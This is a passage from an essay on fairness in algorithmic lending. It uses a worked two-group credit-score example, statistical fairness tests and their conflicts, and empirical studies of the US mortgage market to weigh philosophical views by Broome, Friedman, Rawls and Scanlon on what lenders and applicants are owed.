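This evidence is limited because the researchers selected customers using outcomes already in the data. They showed that a suitable list of customers exists, but not how a lender could find it. A margin in percentage points is also easy to meet when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 3% of one group and 1% of another, the rates are within five points of each other, but people in the first group are three times as likely to get a loan.

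A lender can also come close to equality by approving fewer people. Suppose it keeps its original decisions for group B and gives group A the same mix of approvals, 200 from the high band and 300 from the middle. Both groups now have an approval rate of 50% and a default rate of 11.0%. Among would-be repayers, the lender approves 49.7% in A and 56.0% in B, which narrows the gap from 36 points to about six. But it now refuses 400 of A's safest applicants, group B gains no loans, and the surplus falls to 450.

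In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) suggest a better way to reduce the conflict. They add up a score's departures from calibration and balance, weighted by how many people each departure affects. For any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, they show that this total depends on the score's mean squared error, which measures how far its predictions are from what happens, and on how differently the groups are represented among people with each outcome. They call the product of these two factors the "total unfairness budget".

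In the worked example, the mean squared error is 0.120. Group A makes up 53.0% of would-be repayers and 33.9% of would-be defaulters, a difference of 0.191. Multiplying this difference by the error gives an unfairness budget of 0.023. Because the score is calibrated in both groups, all of this unfairness appears as the nine-point gaps in average scores. Adjusting the score without changing its accuracy can only turn one kind of unfairness into another, and making it less accurate increases the total. Departures in opposite directions can cancel out in the identity, so a small total does not prove that every group is treated fairly.

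Better prediction reduces the conflict between fairness and profit. If the lender could identify the 420 people in the low band who would repay, and approved them alongside the other two bands, it would approve every would-be repayer in both groups. Default rates would be 7.7% in A and 6.5% in B, and the surplus would rise to 1,170. Approval rates would still differ, at 97% and 85%, but most of the other complaints in the table would disappear. No lender has information that good, but the example shows that part of the apparent conflict comes from not knowing who will repay.

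### Do these tests measure fairness at all?

Another response to the theorems is that a conflict between tests matters only if fairness requires passing them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that fairness doesn't require passing most of these tests. He considers eleven statistical tests and describes a prediction method that is plainly fair but fails ten of them.

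Each person in his example receives a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. The method predicts heads if the labeled chance is above one half.

Half of the coins in each room land heads, but the method predicts heads for 60% of the people in room A and 50% in room B. When it predicts heads, it is wrong 25% of the time in A and 40% in B. Among people whose coins land heads, it wrongly predicts tails for 10% in A and 40% in B. If heads meant repaying a loan, the method would fail the tests of equal approval rates, equal default rates and equal opportunity, even though the same share of people in each room would repay. It would fail because room B has more borderline coins. Nobody gets a worse prediction because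 of the room they are in. Of the eleven tests, the method passes only calibration within groups.

If Hedden is right, the theorems don't show that unfairness is inevitable. But his conclusion is only about predictions, and he accepts that a fair prediction can be used to make an unfair decision. He also accepts that a failed test may be evidence that something is wrong, and he mentions different cut-offs for different groups as one possible way to deal with injustice in society without changing the prediction method. So one could agree with him that the score in the worked example is fair and still think that the lender should approve more people from group B.

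Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that his example leaves out what is troubling about judging people. One can toss a coin many times to find its chance of landing heads, but a bank can't run a borrower's life a thousand times, so it looks at how other people with similar records behaved. The 70% chance given to everyone in the low band describes what people like them did, and an applicant might reasonably object to being judged by strangers' defaults. Viganò and colleagues think that such predictions go against a duty to treat people as individuals, though other reasons can outweigh that duty. One condition for using the predictions fairly might then be that the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and a test such as equal error rates could express that condition.

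This reply shows that the coin example does not rule out the tests for loans, but it explicitly leaves open which test, if any, is a requirement. Hedden had also anticipated part of the objection by replacing the coins with real behaviour, such as defaulting, while still assigning people to rooms at random. That random assignment may be the weaker point in his argument, because social groups are not random, and belonging to one can affect a person's income and credit record long before a lender calculates a score.

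Calibration, the one test that he spares, has problems too. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups. This weakens the common defence that a calibrated score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Suppose that 70% of the low band repay in both A and B, but within that band 80% of salaried applicants and 60% of the self-employed repay. The score is calibrated for A and B, yet it means different things for people with different kinds of work. Only perfect predictions are calibrated for every possible group. A lender that reports calibration by race or sex therefore shows something about those groups, but much less about what the score means for an individual applicant.

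### Can decisions change the base rates?

The arithmetic so far treats the share of each group who would repay as fixed. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) consider decisions that can change such shares. Their main example is hiring, where workers improve their skills if doing so raises their chance of a job enough to be worthwhile. An employer that takes this into account can, under some conditions, bring an advantaged and a disadvantaged group to the same level of productivity. The base rates are then equal, so tests that used to conflict can all hold.

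Whether an employer can equalise the groups and still satisfy the tests of fairness depends on how many skills it can reward. In the simplest model, there is one measure of skill and the employer chooses a hiring threshold. The disadvantaged group needs an extra incentive to catch up, so the employer would have to treat the two groups differently, but equal error rates require it to treat them the same. With several skills, only some of which workers can improve, the employer has enough freedom to do both. However, its rule may give the same skill a different weight depending on the worker's group, which some applicants would see as unequal treatment.

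The result is a mathematical possibility that depends on the employer knowing how workers will respond. The proofs also assume only one kind of disadvantage at a time, either lower initial skills or a higher cost of improving them. In a simulation with both, the method came close to satisfying the tests for new workers.

A lender with a single cut-off most closely resembles the simple model in which the method fails. To use the more flexible model, it would need to reward things that applicants can change and that make them more likely to repay. In the worked example, B's repayment share would have to rise by ten points. The theory also describes only where the groups end up, not what happens to applicants or the lender in the meantime.

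### Conflicting tests and conflicting interests

The theorems don't address whether what is good for applicants must be bad for the bank, though the two directors could easily read them as proof that it must.

If group A had the same mix of applicants as group B, with 200 in the high band, 300 in the middle and 500 in the low band, one cut-off would pass all three tests. The lender would still refuse 1,000 people, 700 of whom would have repaid, and approving them would still lose it an average of half a unit per person. The directors could therefore have the same argument even if the groups did not differ.

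A rule can also fail a test of fairness when no party has a reason to object to it. Suppose a foundation covers all the lender's losses and forgives the debts of anyone who can't pay, and no one else is worse off as a result. The lender approves all 2,000 applicants, and no party has a reason to object. But the default rates are 10.5% in A and 20.5% in B, so the rule fails one of the tests. Tests can conflict even when they have similar aims. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) finds incompatibilities among measures that all seem intended to make resources equally effective for every group.

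A conflict of interest can also shrink over time. In the lending model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, loans change people's scores before they apply again. Giving more weight to fairness can then benefit the lender too, if approving disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leads to smaller later losses than refusing them. But borrowers don't always benefit when the lender does. When the model measures the lender's loss by mistaken decisions, the loss can fall because applicants have become less likely to repay, presumably since people who are very unlikely to repay are easier to classify.

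Without the foundation, the lender would earn a surplus of 450 units by approving all 2,000 applicants. It would earn the same surplus from the rule that gives both groups B's mix of approvals and makes only 1,000 loans. That rule's largest gap on the three tests is about six points, compared with ten for approving everyone, so someone who looked only at the gaps would prefer it. But it refuses 800 people who would repay a loan, and they would probably prefer the rule that approves everyone.

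## Is the US mortgage market fair, and by whose test?

US lenders refuse Black mortgage applicants more often than white ones, and the Black applicants they accept default more often. The director who favours lending to deprived applicants could cite the refusals, while the director who worries about losses could cite the defaults. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) starts from both facts and applies six definitions of fairness to the market.

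They had to combine two sources of data because neither included both race and repayment. Lenders report most mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, including the applicant's race and the lender's decision. The companies that collect mortgage payments record who repaid. The researchers kept 211.8 million applications from 2004 to 2023 that lenders had approved or denied. They then matched loans made up to 2021 to payment records by date, amount, ZIP code and similar details, which gave them 39.3 million loans they could follow for two years.

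"Default" here means falling at least 90 days behind within those two years, so a borrower who stopped paying in the fifth year doesn't count. The study doesn't cover interest rates or people who never applied because someone discouraged them.

### Refusals and defaults

The market fails the test of equal approval rates. Lenders turned down Black applicants more often than white ones in every state. The gap was fairly stable until 2016 and then narrowed. Elzayn and colleagues also found that the Black approval rate has stayed above 80% of the white rate in recent years. US employment guidelines generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact.

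That ratio can look reassuring because lenders approve most applications. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) reports that lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. If the white rate had been 9%, the approval rates would have been 82% and 91%. Their ratio, 90%, would pass comfortably, even though lenders would have denied Black applicants twice as often. Rejected applicants would probably care more about the difference in denial rates.

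The market fails the test of equal default rates too. In the matched loans, 8.3% of Black borrowers defaulted, compared with 5.5% of Hispanic, 2.3% of white and 1.8% of Asian borrowers. The gap between Black and white borrowers ranged from 2 to 13 percentage points over the period and grew during the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

Elzayn and colleagues count this gap as a bad outcome for Black borrowers, who bear more of the costs of default. A white applicant who was refused a loan might instead see it as proof that lenders were more lenient with Black applicants.

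To test whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard, we have to compare the default rates of marginal borrowers, the ones who only just got a loan. This idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination. If marginal borrowers in one group default less often than those in the other, the lender has been demanding more of the first group. Average default rates can't show this. In the worked example, group B has the higher average default rate even though the lender uses one cut-off for everybody. Among the riskiest people it approves, those in the middle band, 15% default in both groups.

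### Applicants who got two different answers

Marginal borrowers are hard to find, because two people with the same credit score may not be equally close to a lender's cut-off. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black borrowers defaulted more than white borrowers at every score. A machine-learning model that used many more facts about each loan, though not race, had much the same problem.

The other difficulty is the one that the equal opportunity test always faces, the missing repayment records of refused applicants.

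People who apply to several lenders for the same mortgage help with both problems. If one lender approves and another rejects nearly the same application, the applicant is probably close to the cutoff for approval. If the applicant takes the loan, the payment records show how well someone rejected by another lender repaid.

In *Precision Without Labels*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and Shin (2025) had to infer which applications came from the same person because the data contain no names. They grouped 65.5 million applications from 2018 to 2023 by nine details that should not change between one person's applications, including the census tract, the type of loan and the applicant's race, sex and age. Within each group, they paired applications with similar dates, incomes, loan amounts, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios.

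To check the pairs, they used the fact that nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property. If both applications in a pair led to a loan, they must have come from two people. Let q be the share of all applications that lead to a loan, and m the share of pairs with two loans. Two unrelated applications would both lead to loans with a probability of about q², so

share of wrong pairs ≤ m / q².

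For example, if 70% of applications led to a loan and 4% of the pairs contained two loans, at most about 8% of the pairs could be wrong. With their preferred settings, the researchers produced 314,344 pairs and estimate that 92.3% are correct.

With this method, Elzayn and colleagues found that marginal Black and Hispanic borrowers default more often than marginal white ones. For Black borrowers, this was true in 28 of the 29 states with enough data, though a state could qualify with as few as five Black repeat applicants who had defaulted. The result doesn't support the complaint that lenders hold Black applicants to a stricter standard. Taken at face value, it suggests that lenders hold them to a slightly easier one, which would give marginal white applicants grounds for complaint. Public programmes that encourage lending to minority families could explain the difference. Lenders' models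 could also underestimate Black applicants' risk, or lenders could care about things other than default.

The pairs contain about 1% of the applications, but around 22% of American mortgage applicants apply more than once, so the method probably misses most of these people, and the ones it finds may not be typical. Applicants whose first application failed also tended to report a higher income and ask for a slightly smaller loan the second time than those whose first application succeeded, so some second lenders may have seen a better application than the first lender did.

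A more serious problem is that lenders use different cut-offs. The study proves that a lender judging only risk would pass the marginal test, but the proof assumes that all lenders share one cut-off. Suppose that one lender approves only the high band in the worked example, another approves everybody, and all 2,000 people apply to both. Everyone in the middle and low bands then gets one approval and one rejection. Among them, 75 of the 400 people in group A default (18.8%), as do 195 of the 800 in group B (24.4%). The test would show a gap of more than five points in B's favour, though neither lender considered anyone's group. A mix of strict and lenient lenders could therefore explain some of the real gap, and could even hide a slightly stricter standard for Black applicants.

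### Applicants who repaid

Repeat applicants also allow a rough version of the equal opportunity test. Elzayn and colleagues looked at people who had applied more than once, accepted a loan between 2018 and 2021 and not defaulted. In this group, Black applicants were six percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had all their applications approved. Unlike most people who are refused a loan, those refused in this group can point to a record of payments to support a complaint.

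Among people who defaulted, about 15% of each group had been approved every time, and from 2019 the gap between the groups was close to zero. The study calls these approvals unfair, and lenders have more reason than borrowers to complain about them. Among Black applicants who repaid, the share approved every time was much closer to that of white defaulters than to that of white applicants who repaid.

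The six-point figure captures only part of the gap in equal opportunity, because everyone in this sample found at least one willing lender. Suppose every lender used the worked example's score and cut-off. Anyone who got a loan from one lender would be approved by all the others, so the gap measured this way would be zero. The true gap would still be 36 points, but the measurement would miss it because the sample would exclude the 350 people in group B who would have repaid but could not get a loan.

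Shopping habits may also matter. An applicant who has been approved can get a second approval only by also applying elsewhere, perhaps in search of a better rate. If white applicants do this more often than Black applicants, some of the six points would reflect how people look for mortgages rather than how lenders judge them.

### Applicants who look the same on paper

A refused applicant may also point to someone with the same finances who got a loan. The relevant test, conditional statistical parity, compares denial rates for Black and white applicants after adjusting for other facts about them. Elzayn and colleagues ran this test with several lists of facts. The shortest contained the purpose and size of the loan, the applicant's income and whether there was a co-applicant. Longer ones added the credit score, the ratio of debt payments to income and the size of the loan relative to the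 property's value. Some also included the recommendation of automated underwriting software, which estimates risk for the lender.

Black applicants had a higher denial rate whichever list of factors was adjusted for, but the largest estimate of the gap was more than six times the smallest. A short list can leave out good reasons for a refusal, but adding factors can hide discrimination. If a lender marks people down for a detail that is unrelated to repayment but more common among Black applicants, adjusting for that detail would make the resulting gap disappear. Choosing a list therefore requires a judgement about which reasons a lender may use.

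Bhutta and colleagues examined the narrower complaint that lenders treat people with the same risk factors differently because of race. After adjusting for the software's recommendation, credit score, debts and other risks, they found a remaining gap in denial rates of 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A study of mortgage lending in Boston in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. In the version published in 2025, Bhutta and colleagues conclude that risk factors missing from their data explain at least part of the remaining gap.

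Their evidence for this is indirect. The software cannot use race, yet it approved minority applicants less often, even after the researchers adjusted for every risk factor they could see. It was presumably using something they couldn't see, such as savings. They then measured how strict each lender was with white applicants who had similar records. The unexplained gaps in approval were larger at stricter lenders and close to zero at the least strict ones. The stricter lenders' loans also performed better than the visible risk factors would predict, which fits the idea that these lenders were screening for real risks rather than acting on prejudice.

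Other research finds larger disparities. In *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Hurtado and Sakong report that minority borrowers had less access to credit than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

Even if the gap were zero, a Black applicant who accepted that the lender had treated the application like any other could still object to the rule that produced the refusal. Bhutta and colleagues say that the differences in risk that explain most refusals come partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market.

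### Are lenders judging risk alone?

Under representativeness, the last of the six definitions, the complaint would come from safer applicants whom lenders passed over for riskier ones. Elzayn and colleagues ranked all applicants by estimated risk of default and selected the safest ones, as many as lenders had approved. Black applicants made up a slightly larger share of approved applicants than of this safest group. The difference shrank when the researchers left race out of the risk estimate.

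The researchers also worked out which tests a lender would pass if it considered only the risk of default. The lender in the worked example does this, so its results are a useful comparison.

| What the test compares | Worked example, A and B | US mortgages, white and Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 90% and 50% | Lower for Black applicants |
| Default rates | 8.3% and 11.0% | 2.3% and 8.3% |
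| Default rates of marginal borrowers | 15% and 15% | Higher for Black borrowers |
| Approvals among people who repay | 92.2% and 56.0% | Full approval six points less common for Black applicants |
| Approvals among people who default | 71.4% and 26.8% | Full approval about 15% in both groups |
| Approvals among people with the same record | Equal | Lower for Black applicants |
| Group's share of approvals against its share of the safest applicants | Equal | Slightly higher share of approvals for Black applicants |

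Real lenders know things about applicants that researchers don't, so the last two differences don't show that lenders consider more than risk. The results for marginal borrowers and for defaulters are harder to explain this way, and Elzayn and colleagues conclude from them that the data don't fit a market where lenders consider only default risk. But both results depend on the same small sample of repeat applicants, and the marginal test could fail just because lenders have different cut-offs.

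How a state ranks also depends on the test. In a comparison of 40 states, those with large gaps in denials also tended to have large gaps in defaults, but they tended to look better for Black applicants on the marginal test and on representativeness. No state was in the top ten on all six measures, or in the bottom ten on all six. Western states generally did better than Midwestern ones, and ten states did better than Missouri on every measure.

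This ranking reflects only one party's interests, because Elzayn and colleagues define each measure so that a higher number is worse for Black applicants. A state therefore does better on the marginal test the more often its marginal Black borrowers default compared with its marginal white borrowers. A lender, or a white applicant near the cut-off, might rank the states differently. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether unfair decisions by lenders cause the disparities.

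### Good borrowers whom credit scores miss

Mortgage data include only people who applied. In Elzayn and colleagues' figures, the median credit score was 739 for white applicants and 678 for Black applicants, a gap of 61 points. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports medians of 743 and 604 among Americans in general, a gap of about 140 points. The two sets of scores may not be fully comparable, but many people who expect a refusal presumably never apply, and they are not included in any of the six tests.

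The scores are also wrong in both directions. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) describes research by Nathaniel Hendren and co-authors, who linked credit, tax and census records for more than 25 million Americans. Among people with a score of 650, Black consumers were 14 percentage points more likely than white consumers to later fall seriously behind on a debt. By that comparison, Black consumers' scores were too high. But among 25-year-olds who had never missed a payment and did not miss one afterwards, Black consumers scored over 30 points lower than white consumers.

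A lender has reason to correct the first error, but doing so by lowering Black consumers' scores in general would worsen the second error for those who always pay. This is the conflict between calibration and balance that Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

More precise information could help both sides. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) argue that lenders face more uncertainty about applicants from groups that the credit market has historically served badly. They used the credit records of 50 million people to test how well a widely used score predicted default after a mortgage application. By a standard measure, the score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income applicants. To include people whose applications had failed, they checked whether those people later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. This is another way to deal with the missing repayment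 records, though people may treat a car loan differently from a mortgage.

A better model would not solve this problem. When the researchers trained a separate model for each group, the difference in accuracy hardly changed. About half of the difference came from the credit records themselves, which for disadvantaged applicants often covered fewer loans or fewer years, or contained past defaults. If someone's record consists of one recent credit card, any model has little information for predicting whether they will repay, and a refusal prevents them from building the longer record that might get them approved next time.

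Blattner and Nelson then estimated what would happen if credit scores were equally precise for everyone. The gaps in approval rates shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had been refusing even though lending to them would have been efficient. The rest of the gap remained because the simulation left each group's actual risk of default unchanged.

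## Is a lender owed fairness, or does it only have interests?

Some deprived applicants are bad risks, and even much better credit scores would still show them as bad risks. If the lender in the worked example approves all 600 people in the low band anyway, its surplus falls from 750 units to 450. The director who worries about losses could object that approving them harms the bank, is unfair to the bank, or is wrong all things considered.

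These objections need different kinds of support. We can tell from the bank's accounts whether the policy makes it worse off. Whether the policy is unfair to the bank depends on how others are obliged to treat it. Judging whether the policy is wrong requires weighing everything that matters, including what the loans do for the people who get them.

Harming a lender, treating it unfairly and acting wrongly are different things. A rival that opens across the road with cheaper loans harms the bank, but hardly anyone would call that unfair. A tax only on lenders whose names begin with B would be unfair even if it were too small to notice. A city that takes over a bank's hall to shelter people during a flood, and never pays for it, may treat the bank unfairly and still do the right thing.

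People also use "fair" in different senses, which adds to the confusion. In *Fairness*, Hooker (2005) discusses two popular ones. The first is the equal and impartial application of rules, and in this sense the lender's single cut-off is fair almost by definition. The second is moral rightness all things considered, so "unfair" just means "wrong". Hooker contrasts both with the philosopher John Broome's theory, which keeps the director's three objections separate.

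### What it takes to have a claim

Broome (1990) proposed that fairness means satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of those claims. A reason to give someone a good is a claim when it is also a duty owed to that person. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, gives the example of Abid, who promises to mow Beatrice's lawn because she has broken her leg. He can't keep the promise by mowing Chikako's lawn, however much Chikako would like it.

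Claims can also come from need, desert, gratitude or property rights, though Broome has no complete theory of their sources. Need alone isn't always enough to create a claim. Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that a cook who has run out of onions might have a claim to one from a neighbour he once helped, but from very few other people.

Broome describes a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. The candidates are alike except that one has special talents that make success more likely. Sending her may be the best decision. But her talent doesn't weaken her claim to stay behind, so Broome finds it plausible that fairness requires a lottery.

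A 95% chance of repayment gives a lender a good reason to approve an applicant, because the loan will probably make money. It is less obvious that the lender *owes* more to this applicant than to one with a 70% chance, who may need the money more. If it doesn't, a cut-off that approves only the first applicant treats equal claims unequally. That would be unfair to the second, although the cost of approving such applicants might still justify the cut-off.

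Piller explains that fairness in Broome's theory concerns only how people fare relative to each other, so a lender that refused all 2,000 applicants would treat them with perfect fairness. Refusing everyone would still be wrong because claims ought to be satisfied, which Broome treats as a separate requirement. Either requirement can outweigh the other, so a rule's unfairness is a reason against it but doesn't settle whether to adopt it.

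### Do applicants have a claim to a loan?

Vredenburgh thinks creditworthy people have a claim to loans, because they need them to pursue their plans in a modern society. The claim is on banks as a group rather than on any particular bank, so any one of them can satisfy it. She allows for exceptions, such as when someone in a small town qualifies for only one job and can't afford to move. An applicant in a town with one bank would be in a similar position. She also argues that an employer's published selection criteria amount to a public commitment. If a lender advertised loans for everyone above its cut-off, it would presumably owe a loan to each of them.

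The 350 people in group B who would have repaid but were refused have a complaint against the credit market if every lender turns them away, even if no single lender has broken a duty to them. The complaint is more serious when all lenders use the same score, because someone whom one lender refuses then has no other lender to turn to.

An applicant who would default has a weaker claim to a loan. A loan is money in exchange for a promise to repay, and it's hard to see why anyone would owe one to a person who won't keep the promise. Desperate need might give that person a claim to help, but a grant or a public benefit would meet the need better. However, the lender can't tell in advance who will default.

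Sune Holm's *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) uses Broome's theory to reinterpret the conflict between statistical tests of fairness. Holm argues that the tests share one idea of fairness, the proportional satisfaction of claims, but differ in what they take to give someone a claim. Equal opportunity fits the view that people who would repay have equal claims. Equal default rates compare people whom the lender expects to repay, so they fit the view that claims depend on the lender's prediction. One could add that equal approval rates fit the view that all applicants have the same claim.

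Holm favors outcomes over predictions. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, are not convinced, but they mainly object to an earlier step. Broome recommends that when a good is scarce, people with equal claims to it should get an equal chance of receiving it. Holm's reading of Broome works only if equal rates for two groups give the individuals in them equal chances, and they generally don't.

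In the worked example, the lender approves 56.0% of the people in group B who would repay, but no one in the group has a 56% chance of a loan, because the lender approves everyone in the high and middle bands and rejects everyone in the low band. Even a system that decided partly at random could have equal rates for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, while giving Black women a lower chance than anyone else.

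In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro tries to save Holm's basic idea by asking what caused each decision. He imagines a law school that admits people whose predicted first-year average is above 3.7. A white man has a college average of 3.5 and a test score of 150, and the model predicts 3.8. Suppose a Black woman with the same ability and diligence would have had an average of 3.0 and a score of 145, because of the obstacles she faced. The model would predict 3.5 and the school would reject her. If ability and diligence are the only things that give someone a claim to a place, the school has treated equal claims unequally.

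The test that participants in Luo and colleagues' study liked best changes one fact about an applicant and keeps everything else the same. Castro's version also changes whatever that fact has caused. A low-band applicant in group B could use it to ask whether they would have been in a higher band if they had been born into group A. Castro acknowledges that nobody can observe the answer, and suggests treating gaps between groups as evidence about it. Even if the answer were yes, it would still be unclear whether the lender, which didn't create the disadvantage, is the one who has to make up for it.

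### A lottery instead of a cut-off

Vredenburgh draws a more radical conclusion from Broome. She argues that a cut-off is unfair unless everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none. She recommends a weighted lottery that gives people with stronger claims a better chance, though she accepts that there can be stronger reasons not to use one.

Hooker finds weighted lotteries implausible when claims are very unequal. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save a little finger, even a one in a thousand chance for the finger seems too much. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery in such a case, because neglecting the far stronger claim would be more unfair. But he thinks a weighted lottery is a good idea when claims are nearly equal.

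*Fair by chance?*, a later paper by Holm, has a version for costly medical treatments, in which each patient's chance of treatment should match the predicted probability that it will work for them. If the lender copied this, applicants in the three bands would have chances of a loan of 95%, 85% and 70%. On average, the lender would approve 89.5% of group A and 79.5% of group B, and its surplus would be about 488 units.

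The lottery suits credit less well than medicine. When a hospital has few doses, refusing one patient lets it treat another. But the lender in the worked example has enough money for every loan it expects to be profitable. The lottery would deny loans to about 40 people in the high band and deprive the lender of the profit, without benefiting anyone else. A lender that wanted to respect the low band's claims would do better to approve everyone above the cut-off and hold the lottery among those below it, for as many loans as it could afford to lose money on.

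### Claims on the lender's side

A company has no life to go well or badly, so any claim the lender has must belong to the people who own it, fund it or work for it. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and must run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. If so, the owners have a claim on their managers, but not necessarily on applicants or the public. Nobody owes a lender its 750 units, just as customers don't owe a restaurant a full dining room. But the owners do have property rights, so anyone who takes some of the surplus from them needs a justification.

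Depositors have a stronger claim because the bank has promised to return their money, but that claim is to their deposits, not to the highest possible profit. With a surplus of 450 units instead of 750, the lender can still pay every depositor. The director who mentions a pensioner's savings would need to show that the loans put those savings at risk, which depends on the size of the losses and the bank's reserves.

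It is harder to say whether borrowers who would pay more are owed fairness or only have an interest. An existing borrower with a fixed rate has a contract, but a new customer's wish for a cheap loan is only an interest unless lenders owe people a price that matches their risk. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large US online lender, compared the profitability of its loans across groups, on the reasoning that accurate pricing should make them about equally profitable. The results suggest that the algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men, which would mean that others paid more relative to their risk. Adding race and gender to the risk model could have corrected this, but fair lending law prohibits it.

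Whether those other borrowers had a claim to a lower price depends partly on whether they deserved it. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021) notes that people don't fully control their income or education, although both are important indicators of credit risk. A borrower who is a safe risk because of wealthy parents has done little to deserve a discount, while one who went without holidays for years to pay off a debt has a better case. If both have the same score, the lender will offer them the same price.

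### Who should pay for better access to credit?

The best case for the lender is that making one private lender bear the 300 units divides a public burden unfairly, even if the loans themselves are a good idea. This argument doesn't rely on a right to profit. If society owes deprived people better access to credit because it tolerated their exclusion for decades, then the debt is society's, just as a town that owes its disabled residents a ramp to the town hall can't send the bill to whichever builder happens to work nearby.

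This gives the lender a real claim, of the kind Broome's theory describes, to be treated equally with others who share the duty. The claim would hold even if 300 units were a trivial sum. Because the burden is money, no lottery is needed either. In Vredenburgh's example of two friends at lunch, the one whose meal is twice as expensive should pay two thirds of the bill. The cost of lending can be split too, if people can agree on who owes what.

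Friedman also argues that an executive who lowers profits for a social purpose spends the owners' money, and one who raises prices for it spends the customers'. In effect, the executive imposes a tax and decides how to spend it, though nobody voted for either. Friedman sees no way for executives to know their own "appropriate share" of the cost or the share others should bear.

If the lender in the worked example raised its prices to restore its surplus to 750 after approving the low band, it would have to earn about 18% more from each of the 1,690 repaid loans, assuming that the higher price did not change who applied or repaid. A quarter of the extra money would come from the low-band borrowers who repaid, so some of the people the policy was meant to help would be paying for it.

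One reply is that banks differ from ordinary private firms. They hold public licences, and deposit insurance lets them raise money cheaply because savers don't have to worry about losing it, so the public can reasonably ask for something in return. But banks in the United States already pay premiums for that insurance, although the government backs the fund, and many online lenders take no insured deposits. The reply also supports a duty on every bank in proportion to the benefits it receives, not a duty on the one bank whose director raised the subject to pay for everyone.

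A lender that discriminated in the past owes compensation for that wrong, whether or not it made money by doing so. This is a stronger basis for a debt than the claim that some lenders profited from past exclusion, because a lender that turned away good borrowers out of prejudice gave up the profit on their loans. Those who gained were more likely the firms that sold more expensive credit to families with no alternative.

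That argument can defeat the lender's complaint, but only if the lender has such a history. A company founded ten years ago has none. Shareholders who bought into an old bank last year bought a company along with its debts, and compensation for its past wrongs could be one of them, even if the shareholders had no part in those wrongs. That compensation would be due to the people the bank wronged, and perhaps to their children, but a low cut-off for group B today would reach only some of them and would also help people with no connection to the bank's past.

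The most practical reply is that the lender need not bear the whole cost. In the worked example, a public guarantee would have to cover about 1.67 of the 4 units lost on each low-band default for those loans to break even. All 600 people would get a loan, the surplus would stay at 750, and taxpayers would pay the 300 units. Taxpayers also have a claim to fair treatment, and a guarantee for the full loss would be too generous because the lender would keep 420 units of profit on loans whose losses the public had covered.

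This reply accepts the lender's point that others should contribute, but it leaves open what the lender should do in a country with no guarantee. Friedman rejects the objection that social problems are too urgent for slow political processes. In his view, people who make it have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way undemocratically. But most voters may favour wider access to credit even though the legislature hasn't acted. And a lender that shouldn't have to pay the whole bill may still owe its own share when others don't pay theirs.

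Friedman's doctrine leaves some room for lenders to consider more than profit. He has no objection to an individual proprietor who spends their own money on a good cause, or to owners who set up a company for a charitable purpose. He also requires profit-seeking to stay within ethical custom as well as the law. If custom came to include giving deprived applicants a reasonable chance, a manager who did so would be following Friedman's rules. His argument also has a gap, because owners can't free themselves of a duty by hiring someone else to run the business. If they owe something to applicants, the manager who acts for them has to take account of it.

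### Rawls, Scanlon and Freeman

The director who favours deprived applicants might appeal to John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged (*A Theory of Justice*, 1971). *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) uses Rawls's theory of justice to choose between statistical measures of fairness that can't all hold at once.

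But Rawls meant the principle for society's basic institutions taken together, and applying it to a single lender can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Suppose two lenders each choose between an unequal plan and a plan worth 4 units each to Ana and Ben. The first lender's unequal plan gives Ana 9 and Ben 3, and the second lender's gives Ana 3 and Ben 9. If each lender protects whoever would do worst under its own plan, both choose equality, and Ana and Ben get 8 units each. If both lenders choose the unequal plans, Ana and Ben get 12 each.

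A defender of Buijsman's approach could answer that some scoring systems work like a basic institution. If every lender relied on the same score, or a regulator wrote one rule for the whole market, the rule would shape people's prospects in much the way a tax does. Even then, the principle would apply to credit, taxes and benefits as a whole. The least advantaged might be people too poor to apply for a loan, and a cash payment might do more for them. Nothing in the principle requires the money to come from the lender. (How egalitarian ideas turn into formulas for a lending rule is a later topic.)

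In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that people should act on principles that no one could reasonably reject. His test compares one person's objection with another's without adding them up. Suppose the bank has 1,000 equal shareholders, and approving the low band costs each of them 0.3 units. A refused applicant who would have repaid may lose the chance to start a business. The applicant seems to have a stronger objection than any single shareholder.

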